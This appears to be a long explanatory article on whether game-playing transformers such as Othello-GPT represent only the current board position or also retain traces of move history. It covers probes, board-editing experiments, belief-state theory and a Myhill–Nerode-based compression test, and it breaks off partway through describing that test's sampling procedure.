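# Whether game-playing models represent only the current position, and how to test their hidden states for traces of the move history

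## Positions, move histories and what "Markovian" means for a hidden state

Some neural networks learn a board game only from written records of moves. Such a network receives the moves of a game one at a time, much as a language model receives words, and learns to predict the next one. It is never given the board, so to predict legal moves reliably it must infer something about where the pieces are from the list of moves. Researchers study these networks because of a wider dispute over whether language models, by learning to continue sequences, form an internal model of whatever produced them or learn only a long list of surface correlations. Board games are useful for testing this because researchers can compute the true state of the board and compare it with what the network represents.

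In Othello, chess and many similar games, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and from then on the rules treat those games alike. A network's internal state might depend only on the position, or it might also carry traces of the moves that led there. The first case is usually called "Markovian", a term from the theory of random processes, where a state is Markovian if the past affects the future only through that state. Positions in board games have this property by design, at least for legal moves. Applied to a network's internal state, the word covers several different claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

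### Othello and its transcripts

Black and White play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are lettered a to h from left to right, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with White's discs on d4 and e5 and Black's on e4 and d5. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by outflanking, which means placing a disc so that an unbroken line of opposing discs has the player's own discs at both ends. The player then flips the discs in between. The line can be a row, a column or a diagonal, and one move may flip discs along several lines. A move that flips nothing is illegal. A player without a legal move passes, the game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

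Discs never leave their squares, so a record of the moves shows which squares are occupied. Their colours are harder to follow because a disc can be flipped many times. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurately a classifier could predict a square's contents without tracking flips. Given only simple facts about the square, mainly whether anyone had played there, who and how long ago, the classifier was right about 80% of the time overall and about 65% of the time on occupied squares. Doing better requires working out which discs each move flipped.

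A written Othello game is a list of the squares played. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) represents each game as a sequence of tokens, using 60 in all, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The list doesn't record colours or flips. It doesn't mark passes either, so a reader must work out when a player had no legal move and the other player moved twice in a row.

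### Othello-GPT, hidden states and probes

Li and colleagues trained a network on these lists and named it Othello-GPT. It is a small transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models) with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and vectors of 512 numbers. They didn't tell it the rules or which tokens stand for neighbouring squares. One version learned from tournament games, drawn from two online collections totalling about 140,000 games. The other learned from 20 million computer-generated games of legal but otherwise random moves. Both versions were trained only to predict the next move in the record, not to win.

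The network replaces each move in the list with a vector of 512 numbers, the move's embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the move's place in the list. In each layer, attention heads update every move's vector with information from the vectors at earlier moves, but not later ones, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. After the eighth layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at the latest move into a probability for each of the 60 tokens. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next.

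The *hidden state* is the network's vector at a given layer after a given move. Each move has nine hidden states, counting the embedding stage, so a claim about the hidden state is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves very well. Li and colleagues checked its top-ranked move at every step of games it had not seen. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time in the version trained on random games and 5.17% of the time in the version trained on tournament games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained the network without any game that opened with c4, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Garg re-tested the released random-game model in 2026 and found that its prediction was legal at 58,958 of 58,992 points in fresh games, or 99.94%. Directly after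 a pass, the figure fell to 98.67%, so the missing pass marks do reduce the model's accuracy.

To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and predicts some property, such as whether a given square is black, white or empty. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and picks the answer with the highest score; a nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the hidden state and the scores. High accuracy on games not used to train the probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to determine the square, at least for a classifier of that kind. It doesn't show whether the hidden state also contains traces of the moves that led to the position.

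### A game as a finite automaton

The rules of Othello do not depend on the move history. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for building variants of the game, makes this explicit by defining a game as a starting board, a validation rule that maps a board to its legal moves, and an update rule that maps a move and a board to the next board. Neither rule takes the earlier moves as an input.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) frames the problem using a deterministic finite automaton, the standard computer science model for systems of this kind. An automaton has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of symbols, a transition function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states. For Othello, the alphabet is the 60 playable squares. A state is a position, and the transition function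 places the disc, makes the flips and determines who moves next. Any illegal move takes the automaton to a reject state that it can't leave, and every other state is accepting. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the legal move sequences, whether or not the game is finished.

A position has to include everything the rules depend on. In Othello, that is the board and the side to move. The number of discs doesn't always determine the side to move, because players sometimes pass. In chess, a position also has to include castling rights, available en passant captures, the halfmove clock and repetitions, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out.

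We can define when two histories are equivalent using only the set of legal lists, without knowing anything about boards or discs. Histories s and t are *equivalent* if, for every continuation x, the list s followed by x is legal exactly when t followed by x is legal. All histories equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) paraphrases this by saying that two histories merge when no continuation can separate them.

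John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise a set of lists if and only if the set has finitely many of these equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class, and for any two of its states, some continuation is acceptable from one but not from the other.

The smallest automaton has the classes themselves as its states. If histories s and t are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same further move a, because any continuation x of the longer histories is the continuation "a, then x" of the shorter ones. The current class and the next move therefore determine the next class, which defines the transition function. An automaton with fewer states would have to send two histories from different classes to the same state. It would then treat all their continuations alike and get at least one wrong.

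In Othello, histories that reach the same position are always equivalent, but equivalent histories can reach different positions. All finished games are equivalent, whatever their final boards look like, because no legal move can follow any of them. Swapping the colour of every disc and giving the move to the other player also leaves the legal continuations unchanged, since the list of moves doesn't record colours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) labels each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, so two positions that differ only by this swap get the same labels. A model that only has to predict legal moves could therefore represent slightly less than the full position without predicting any worse.

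Separating two states may take a long continuation. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and any column with room is a legal move. Boards with different piles allow the same seven next moves as long as no column is full. For one pair of boards they examine, the shortest separating continuation has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal after both. Matching lists of legal next moves are therefore weak evidence that two histories are equivalent.

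### Two move orders, one position

Different sequences of moves in Othello often lead to the same position. Analysts estimate that the game has at most 10²⁸ legal positions and a game tree of about 10⁵⁸, so an enormous number of histories must lead to the average position. Two histories that reach the same position are *transposing histories*, after the chess term "transposition".

Two short games show how this happens. In both, Black opens with f5 and White replies with d6. Black then plays c3 before c4 in one game and c4 before c3 in the other. The table lists each move with its captures and, in brackets, the disc at the far end of the captured line.

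| Move | Player | c3 first | Flips | c4 first | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 (d5) | f5 | e5 (d5) |
| 2 | White | d6 | d5 (d4) | d6 | d5 (d4) |
| 3 | Black | c3 | d4 (e5) | c4 | d4 (e4) |
| 4 | White | d3 | d4 (d5) | d3 | d4 (d5) |
| 5 | Black | c4 | d4 (e4) | c3 | d4 (e5) |

In both games the disc on d4 turns black, then white, then black again. Black captures it once along the diagonal from c3 to e5 and once along the row from c4 to e4, and only the order of the two captures differs. After five moves both games stand as follows, with White to move:

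```
    a b c d e f g h
1   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
3   . . B W . . . .
4   . . B B B . . .
5   . . . W B B . .
6   . . . W . . . .
7   . . . . . . . .
8   . . . . . . . .
```

The two histories were not equivalent one move earlier. After f5 d6 c3 d3, Black may play e3, because the white disc on d3 lies between e3 and the black disc on c3. After f5 d6 c4 d3, c3 is empty, so e3 captures nothing and is illegal. The single move e3 therefore distinguishes the two histories after four moves, but no continuation of any length distinguishes them after the fifth.

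The five-move pair is a flawed test for a network because one list ends in c4 and the other in c3. The hidden states differ simply because the last token does. Adding White's b3 to both lists fixes this. The move is legal and captures c3, which lies between b3 and d3 on the row, and c4, which lies between b3 and d5 on the diagonal. In both cases, White then has b3, c3, c4, d3, d5 and d6, Black has d4, e4, e5 and f5, and Black is to move. The lists are now f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 b3 and f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 b3. They end in the same move and contain the same six moves, each by the same player. The only difference is that c3 and c4, the third and fifth moves, are swapped.

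### Four properties that come apart

For a move history h, q(h) is the resulting position, z(h) is the hidden state at a chosen layer after the last move, and p(h) gives the network's probabilities for the next move. Four properties of the hidden state could each be called "Markovian".

*Sufficiency* means that the position can be worked out from the hidden state, that is, some function g satisfies g(z(h)) = q(h) for every history h. Probes for the contents of squares test this property.

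*History invariance* means that transposing histories give the same hidden state, so z(h) = z(k) whenever q(h) = q(k). A hidden state with this property contains no information beyond the position.

*Output invariance* requires the predictions to be equal, p(h) = p(k), whenever q(h) = q(k), but places no condition on the hidden states. Vafa and colleagues test a related but looser condition, that a model accepts the same continuations after two transposing histories. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a small threshold. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games almost always passes this test, while the version trained on tournament games almost never does.

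A hidden state has a *closed update* if the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next move, so that z(h followed by a) = u(z(h), a) for some function u. The position has this property because the game's update rule is such a function.

A network whose hidden state was a copy of the move list would show how these properties differ. The copy would fit easily, since a choice among 60 tokens takes just under six bits, a complete game takes fewer than 360 bits, and the hidden state consists of 512 numbers. The copy is sufficient, because replaying the moves gives the position. It has a closed update, because adding the next move to the present copy gives the next one. If the last stage of the network replays the game and assigns probabilities from the resulting position, the predictions are also output-invariant and never illegal. Yet the hidden state has no history invariance,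 because it keeps the whole move history.

Both of the usual measurements could miss such a network. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model accepts exactly the legal next moves after every history, it also accepts exactly the legal continuations of any length. The move-copying network meets that standard. A probe with enough capacity to replay the game would also score perfectly on this network, and Garg sets the highest attainable score for any Othello probe at exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A weak probe, such as a linear classifier, is more informative because it cannot be expected to replay a game. If it reads the colours of the discs with high accuracy, the network has probably carried out the flips by that layer, though the same vector could still contain the move list alongside the finished board.

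Other hypothetical hidden states have some of the properties without the others, in different combinations. The table applies only if the predictions depend on the hidden state alone.

| What the hidden state holds | Sufficiency | History invariance | Output invariance | Closed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole move list | Yes | No | Depends on the last stage | Yes |
| The same vector after every history | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
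| The number of black discs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The position and the move three before the latest | Yes | No | Depends on the last stage | No |
| The position and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vafa and colleagues give an example of a constant vector that performs well. In their simplified Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. The model retains nothing of the move history, but it also has no information about the board. History invariance is therefore useful only when combined with sufficiency.

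The number of black discs depends only on the position, but it has no closed update, because the same move can flip one disc on one board and four on another. A hidden state consisting of the position and the move three before the latest has no closed update either, as the worked pair shows. After five moves, both games have the same position and that earlier move is d6 in both, so the two hidden states are identical. After b3 is played in both games, the earlier move is c3 in one and c4 in the other, whereas a closed update would have produced the same state in both.

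Some of these properties imply others. A hidden state that is both sufficient and history-invariant must have a closed update, because the hidden state determines the position, the rules determine the next position, and only one hidden state corresponds to that next position. At the last layer, history invariance implies output invariance, because the classifier that produces the probabilities has no other input. This does not hold at a middle layer, because the layers above it also use the vectors at earlier moves, which can reintroduce traces of the path.

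For the same reason, nothing in a transformer's design guarantees a usable closed update. The network computes each hidden state from the vectors at all the earlier moves, not from the previous hidden state alone. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a training objective to encourage such an update. The network learns to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. The aim is a belief state, a summary of the past that is as good as the full past for predicting the future. The added objective suggests that ordinary next-move training does not reliably produce this property.

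### Why identical vectors are too much to ask

Taken literally, history invariance requires two vectors to agree in all 512 numbers. A transformer will almost never satisfy this, for a reason that has little to do with what it has learned about the game.

The architecture partly explains this. The hidden state at a move starts as the embedding of that move plus the vector for its place in the list, and each layer adds to what is already there. It therefore starts from the embedding of c4 after f5 d6 c3 d3 c4, and from the embedding of c3 after f5 d6 c4 d3 c3. The network would have to cancel that difference exactly to produce the same vector for both sequences, and doing so has no benefit when the remaining difference does not affect the predictions. The six-move pair avoids this, since both hidden states start from b3 in sixth place. In the first layer, the attention heads then draw on the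 same six moves, and only the place vectors attached to c3 and c4 can make the results differ.

The two hidden states will almost certainly differ. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer of this type, two different inputs give different final hidden states at the last token, with probability one. The distance between the two hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has probability zero of landing on it. A single setting of the weights that separates the inputs rules out the first case. If the last tokens differ, their embeddings already separate the inputs. If the difference is further back, as with the b3 pair, one can set an attention head to concentrate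 on the first place where the lists differ. The paper also shows that gradient descent does not move randomly initialised weights onto the thin set. The proof needs smooth activation functions, such as the GELU that GPT models commonly use.

Their experiments on ordinary language models agree with the theorem. Among 100,000 text prompts, which make about five billion pairs, they found no two with the same hidden state at the last token. But some pairs were very close. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

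The theorem makes the strict versions of the properties useless for comparing networks, because whether they hold doesn't depend on whether a network has learned anything about Othello. If the final hidden state identifies the entire history, then strict history invariance is false of every such network. Strict sufficiency is true of every one, because some function recovers the history from the hidden state, and the history determines the position. A closed update also exists for every one, because the history can be recovered in the same way. The existence of such a function doesn't mean that the history can be recovered in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct the exact text from the hidden states at all its tokens, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last hidden state to future work.

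A useful definition of history invariance must allow for degrees and specify the observer. Nixon's work on planning similarly treats two histories as the same if no agent with a fixed, limited memory can distinguish them by anything it does afterwards, even though a more powerful agent might. For hidden states, the limited observer can be a probe of modest capacity or the later layers of the network. With the b3 pair, we can test whether the two vectors lie much closer together than the vectors for two different positions reached in the same number of moves and with the same last move. We can also test whether a simple probe can recover whether c3 or c4 came first, and whether swapping one vector for the other changes the predictions.

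## The view that the hidden state tracks the board

The simplest explanation of Othello-GPT's accuracy is that it computes the board from the moves, then uses the board to find the legal squares. On this view, the hidden state effectively encodes the position. The idea goes back to two studies of this network, from 2022 and 2023. Later work has extended it to other architectures and other rules, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect it.

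### Reading the board

Li and colleagues saved Othello-GPT's hidden states during games and paired them with the true contents of each square (black, white or empty). They trained separate probes for each layer on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, which is no better than Garg's classifier, which didn't track flips. Probes with one extra layer had much lower error rates.

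| Network | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 7 | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 12.8% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Trained on random games | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The untrained network serves as a control, because its hidden states also carry some information about the moves. If the probe could replay the game by itself, it should do well there too. The probe doesn't do well on the untrained network, which suggests that training put the board, or something close to it, into the hidden states. In the network trained on random games, the probe's error falls steadily up to the seventh layer, as one would expect if the network works out the flips in stages.

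In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure of the linear probes to the labels. The failure had looked like a sign that the network stores the board in some complicated form. When they labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy in a late layer, compared with about 75% using black and white. This considerably strengthened the case that the hidden state tracks the board, because a linear probe can't work out the board from the moves itself.

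Nanda's informal write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, explains why the old labels, black and white, hid the pattern. The network predicts moves for both sides, so it is natural for it to represent whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. If one direction in the space of hidden states represents this, a black disc that stays where it is lies on the positive side when Black is to move and on the negative side one move later. Over a whole game, black discs fall on both sides about equally often, so no single direction separates them from white ones. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes succeeded by combining whose turn it was with whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

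Nanda and colleagues also traced how the model encodes empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy each played move into the later vectors. The copied signal points roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. After this one step, a probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. A sum of such signals need not depend on the order of the moves, so this part of the board code could be largely independent of the path to the position.

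### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the board represented in the hidden state and looked at whether the predicted moves changed. They took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the hidden state at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe classified that square as holding a different disc. Later layers also draw on the vectors at earlier moves, which still encode the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fifth to the last.

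They then compared the predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. A move counted as predicted if its probability was more than half of what each legal move would get in an even split. Each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed counted as one error. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited network averaged 2.23 errors and the edited network averaged 0.22.

A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the network could hardly have found the right predictions for such boards by treating the edited vector as a familiar game. The result therefore counts against the possibility that the hidden state holds only a sequence of moves, which the probe translates into a board that the network doesn't use in its own calculations.

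Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "current player" direction for that square to the hidden state at every layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The network therefore uses the probe's directions in much the way the researchers interpret them.

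Part of how the network uses the board can be seen in single neurons, the units of the feed-forward networks inside each layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from facts about the game. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a square legal, such as a diagonal with an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they instead fixed the neurons at their average values.

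The trees' inputs included the board, the latest move and the discs that move had flipped. So the experiment shows that these neurons follow compact rules about the current state of play, but not that they depend on the board alone. The causal result also doesn't hold for every game. In some chess models, the board that probes recover has little effect on the model's moves.

### Other architectures and other rules

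Both founding studies examined one small network, so its representation of the board might have been specific to that design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When predicting two moves at once, the models had higher error rates, between 2.8% and 6.2%.

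Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether the models had learned similar representations. They fed the same games to two models and looked for a linear map from one model's final hidden states to the other's. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models and the method. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probe results.

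Treating the alignment as evidence of a shared board seems too generous. The aligned models had each learned from only 20,000 games, and with that much training the versions trained on random games still made illegal predictions between 24% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common wasn't an accurate board. The method also compares two models on the same list of moves, so two models that both stored the list would align well too. The result on legal moves is solid, but the alignment can't distinguish a shared board from a shared record of the moves.

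An ordinary linear probe learns 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* builds these directions from shared parts. Its probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and maps the hidden state to a matrix B that relates squares to labels. The score for a label on a square is rᵀBf. This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size lowers its accuracy to 85%.

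The learned square vectors also resemble the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the board. Some of this resemblance could come from regularities in Othello boards rather than from the network, so the researchers trained the same probe on artificial codes in which each square and label had a random vector. Row and column distances between squares explained 24% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for those codes, and 54% for Othello-GPT.

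Edits made through the new probe bring errors close to zero, even when they change several squares at once. However, the researchers tried a range of edit strengths on each test case, which makes low errors easier to reach. They don't claim that the network uses this factored form.

*MetaOthello* tested the view by training each network on two games at once. One Othello variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line. Another, DelFlank, removes captured discs from the board and lets players move next to any disc of their own. A third, Iago, keeps the standard rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. If the networks had learned separate lists of statistics for each game, directions found in the hidden state for one game should be of little use in the other.

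Edits using the standard game's probes changed the predicted moves in NoMidFlip and DelFlank almost as well as edits using each variant's own probes. The standard game's probe directions and Iago's had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The encoding of the board therefore doesn't depend on which tokens name the squares.

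The mixed networks also encoded the odds on each game. The same opening moves are often legal in both games, so predicting the next move well requires estimating how likely each game is. If a game has n legal moves at some step, the move played has a probability of 1/n under that game. The odds therefore depend on the product of these fractions over all the earlier steps. Two move orders can reach the same standard position through boards with different numbers of legal moves, and so produce different odds. In the mixture of the standard game and NoMidFlip, probes recovered these odds with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. A network trained on one game has no such need to encode the move history, but the result shows that a hidden state can hold information about both the board and the moves that led to it.

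### Why a good predictor might track the position

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect the hidden state to encode the board. It treats training data as the output of a hidden process that moves between states and emits a token at each step. A reader who sees only the tokens can't always tell which state the process is in, and can at best assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities is the belief state.

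Suppose η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities. Each token x has a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the reader multiplies η by T(x) and rescales the result to sum to one. The new belief state depends only on the old one and the new token, so belief states have a closed update by construction.

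A model needs to keep the full belief state to predict well, because two belief states may give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for a later token. If the model merges them, it will predict worse later. Training on the next token alone can therefore still favour a hidden state that holds the information needed to predict all later tokens.

Shai and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial processes. One process has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and these points form an intricate fractal. They trained a transformer on the process's tokens, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional hidden states to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped hidden states, even when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. It vanished when they shuffled the belief states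 among the inputs.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, but the transformer represented them differently. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the represented ones, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. The full set of belief states appeared only when the researchers joined the hidden states of all the layers.

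Othello fits this scheme. Anyone who has read all the moves knows the exact position, and if the players choose moves based only on the position, it also fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. Shai and colleagues conclude that in games with full information, such as Othello and chess, belief states correspond to board states, which would explain why researchers keep finding representations of the board in these networks. All move histories that lead to the same position then share one belief state, and a predictor that kept only the belief state would have no trace of which history occurred.

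They also point out that a network playing Othello would have to compress their geometry. The geometry gives each possible state its own corner in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are states, and Othello has far more positions than the hidden state has dimensions.

A model might fit the board into its hidden state by representing each square separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running side by side, combined into a single stream of tokens. Describing the five processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while describing them separately takes only 10 in total. The trained networks used about 10. At two dimensions per square, a separate description of a board's 64 squares would take 128 dimensions, which would fit comfortably in the hidden state.

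A list of what stands on each square describes a known Othello board completely. Describing dependent parts separately, such as neighbouring squares, loses information only when there is uncertainty about how the parts go together, and a reader of the full game has none. Because these experiments used artificial processes, nobody has yet shown that Othello-GPT arrives at its code for this reason, but the size of the belief space is no longer a serious objection.

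The argument has a larger gap. The theorem behind it concerns recurrent networks, which must carry all their information about earlier moves in one state. A transformer can attend to the vectors of all the earlier moves, and Shai and colleagues present the claim for transformers as a hypothesis. In either kind of network, the theorem requires only that the belief state be present, so the hidden state may also contain other information.

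### How far the evidence reaches

The probes' accuracy of 99.6% per square, or about one wrong square in every four boards, strongly supports *sufficiency* in the version trained on random games. However, the probes cover only the board. Nanda and colleagues inferred the side to move from whether the move number was odd or even, which gives the wrong side after a pass.

The tournament version is much weaker. The best nonlinear probe gets 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, use this version to argue that near-perfect legal play and near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised sequence statistics. The move-copying network showed that this warning is sound in principle, but the tournament version is a less convincing example because it falls well short of perfect on both measures.

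The edits indirectly support *output invariance*. After an edit, most of the hidden state still reflects the original game, yet the predicted moves follow the new board. Traces of the move history therefore have little effect on which moves the network treats as legal. They might still shift probability between legal moves, which the scoring could miss because it only checks whether each move's probability exceeds a threshold.

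For *history invariance* the probes provide no evidence at all, however accurate they are. For each position q, let m(q) be the average hidden state over all the histories that reach it. Any hidden state can then be written as

z(h) = m(q(h)) + r(h),

where r(h) is whatever distinguishes this history from the others with the same position. History invariance means that r(h) is zero. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which gives Wm(q(h)) + Wr(h). The correct labels depend only on the position, so training favours a W that responds to the first term and ignores the second. A perfect score requires Wr(h) to be too small to change any answer, but sets no limit on r(h).

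The hidden state has ample room for r(h) in directions that the probe ignores. The probe's answer for a square depends only on the differences between three scores, so two numbers determine the answer for each square and 128 determine it for the whole board. Since the hidden state has 512 dimensions, it can change in at least 384 independent directions without changing the probe's output, which is more than enough to hold a complete move list.

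A perfect probe gives the same 64 answers for the two histories that end in b3, whether their hidden states are nearly identical or far apart. Testing the probe on more games wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the test compares each hidden state only with a label, never with the hidden state of a transposing history. The linear maps that Shai and colleagues fitted to belief states have the same limitation.

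Two findings suggest that r(h) isn't negligible. First, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read which discs the latest move had flipped, which the position doesn't show. The probes scored about 97 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed flips against false alarms. Second, the network uses this information. Removing the "flipped" signal for one disc shifted the predictions towards a board where that disc had not flipped, and cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

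Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares whose state was neither very recent nor very old. Two histories that reach the same board can differ in when a disc last flipped, so a probe may be more accurate after one than after the other. Neither study compared such histories directly, so neither measured how far apart their hidden states are.

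The evidence for a *closed update* is even weaker. Li and colleagues edited only the vectors at the latest move and scored only the next prediction, so their results don't show whether an edited board would survive another move. In one example, they changed the disc on c4 at the fifth layer, but the network restored the original by the sixth, so they had to repeat the edit through the remaining layers. The network must have recovered the disc from the vectors at earlier moves or from parts of the same vector that the edit left unchanged. Either way, it had another record of the board, or of the moves that produced it, besides the one found with the probe.

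## The view that the path survives, and the test built on equivalent histories

If a network keeps a record of the moves as well as the board that a probe finds, that record may affect its predictions. The network could then represent the board well and still predict differently after two move orders that lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues argue that many sequence models do this. They test the models' behaviour by comparing the continuations that a model accepts after different histories with those that the rules allow. The version of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games fails this test almost completely, and so do some street-navigation models whose next steps are nearly always legal.

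### Why next-move accuracy misleads

Researchers usually check whether a model's top-ranked next move is legal. In the simplified Connect Four that Vafa and colleagues use, the uniform model, which gives every column the same probability, passes this check almost every time. With 1,000 rows, each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible positions, so every move in those positions is legal.

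Perfect next-move prediction would be much stronger evidence. A model accepts a move if it gives that move a probability above the threshold ε. If a model accepts exactly the legal next moves after every history, it also accepts exactly the legal continuations of every length. Vafa and colleagues call this recovering the automaton.

The proof splits a continuation into single moves. The moves a, b, c are legal after a history s exactly when a is legal after s, b is legal after "s, a", and c is legal after "s, a, b", because a game that has broken the rules can't become legal again. Each condition concerns a single next move after some history, and the model is right about all of those, so it is right about the whole continuation. Conversely, a model that is right about every continuation is right about every next move, since a single move is a continuation of length one.

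The theorem requires the model to be right about every move after every history. The usual check tests only the top-ranked move on a sample of histories, so it misses illegal moves that the model ranks second or third and legal moves that it rejects. A model can also be nearly right and still be far from recovery. The uniform model of Connect Four violates the theorem's condition in fewer than 1% of positions, yet it doesn't distinguish between any two positions.

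### The boundary between two positions

A model that separates two positions must respond differently to some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues define the *Myhill–Nerode interior* of positions q and r as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* from q to r contains the continuations that are legal from q but become illegal from r only at the last move.

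After four moves in each of the two Othello games from the first section, it is Black's turn. After f5 d6 c3 d3, Black's legal moves are c2, c4, c5, c6, c7 and e3. After f5 d6 c4 d3, they are c2, c3, c5, c6, c7, e2 and e6. The boundary from the first position to the second therefore contains c4 and e3, and the boundary in the other direction contains c3, e2 and e6. The moves c2, c5, c6 and c7 are legal in both positions, so they lie in the interior, and any longer continuation in either boundary must begin with one of them.

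The same definition applies to a model if "accepted" replaces "legal". Let history s lead to position q and history t to position r. Write L(q) for the continuations legal from q, A(s) for those the model accepts after s, B(q, r) for the true boundary and Bₘ(s, t) for the model's boundary. Two scores compare the boundaries:

recall = |B(q, r) ∩ (A(s) \ A(t))| / |B(q, r)|

precision = |Bₘ(s, t) ∩ (L(q) \ L(r))| / |Bₘ(s, t)|

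Vertical bars denote the size of a set, and A(s) \ A(t) is the set of continuations accepted after s but not after t. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model also treats as separating. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate the positions.

Suppose we count only single moves, and a model accepts e3 after both four-move games and wrongly rejects c7 after the second. The model's boundary from the first game to the second is then c4 and c7, while the true boundary is c4 and e3. Recall is one half because the model's boundary omits e3, and precision is one half because c7 is legal in both games. The uniform model of Connect Four accepts every move after every history, so its recall is zero for every pair of different positions.

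### The compression test

Transposing histories reach the same position, so the true boundary between them is empty and recall is undefined. If the model's boundary contains anything, none of it can be correct, so precision is 0. If the model's boundary is also empty, Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1. Each pair of histories therefore passes or fails, and the final score is the average of these results.

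No one can check every continuation, because their number grows exponentially with length. The researchers sample them instead. For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them visited. Take two different histories, s and t, that lead to it.
2. Give the model s and let it continue to the end of the game, drawing each move from its own probabilities but using only moves above ε = 0.01.
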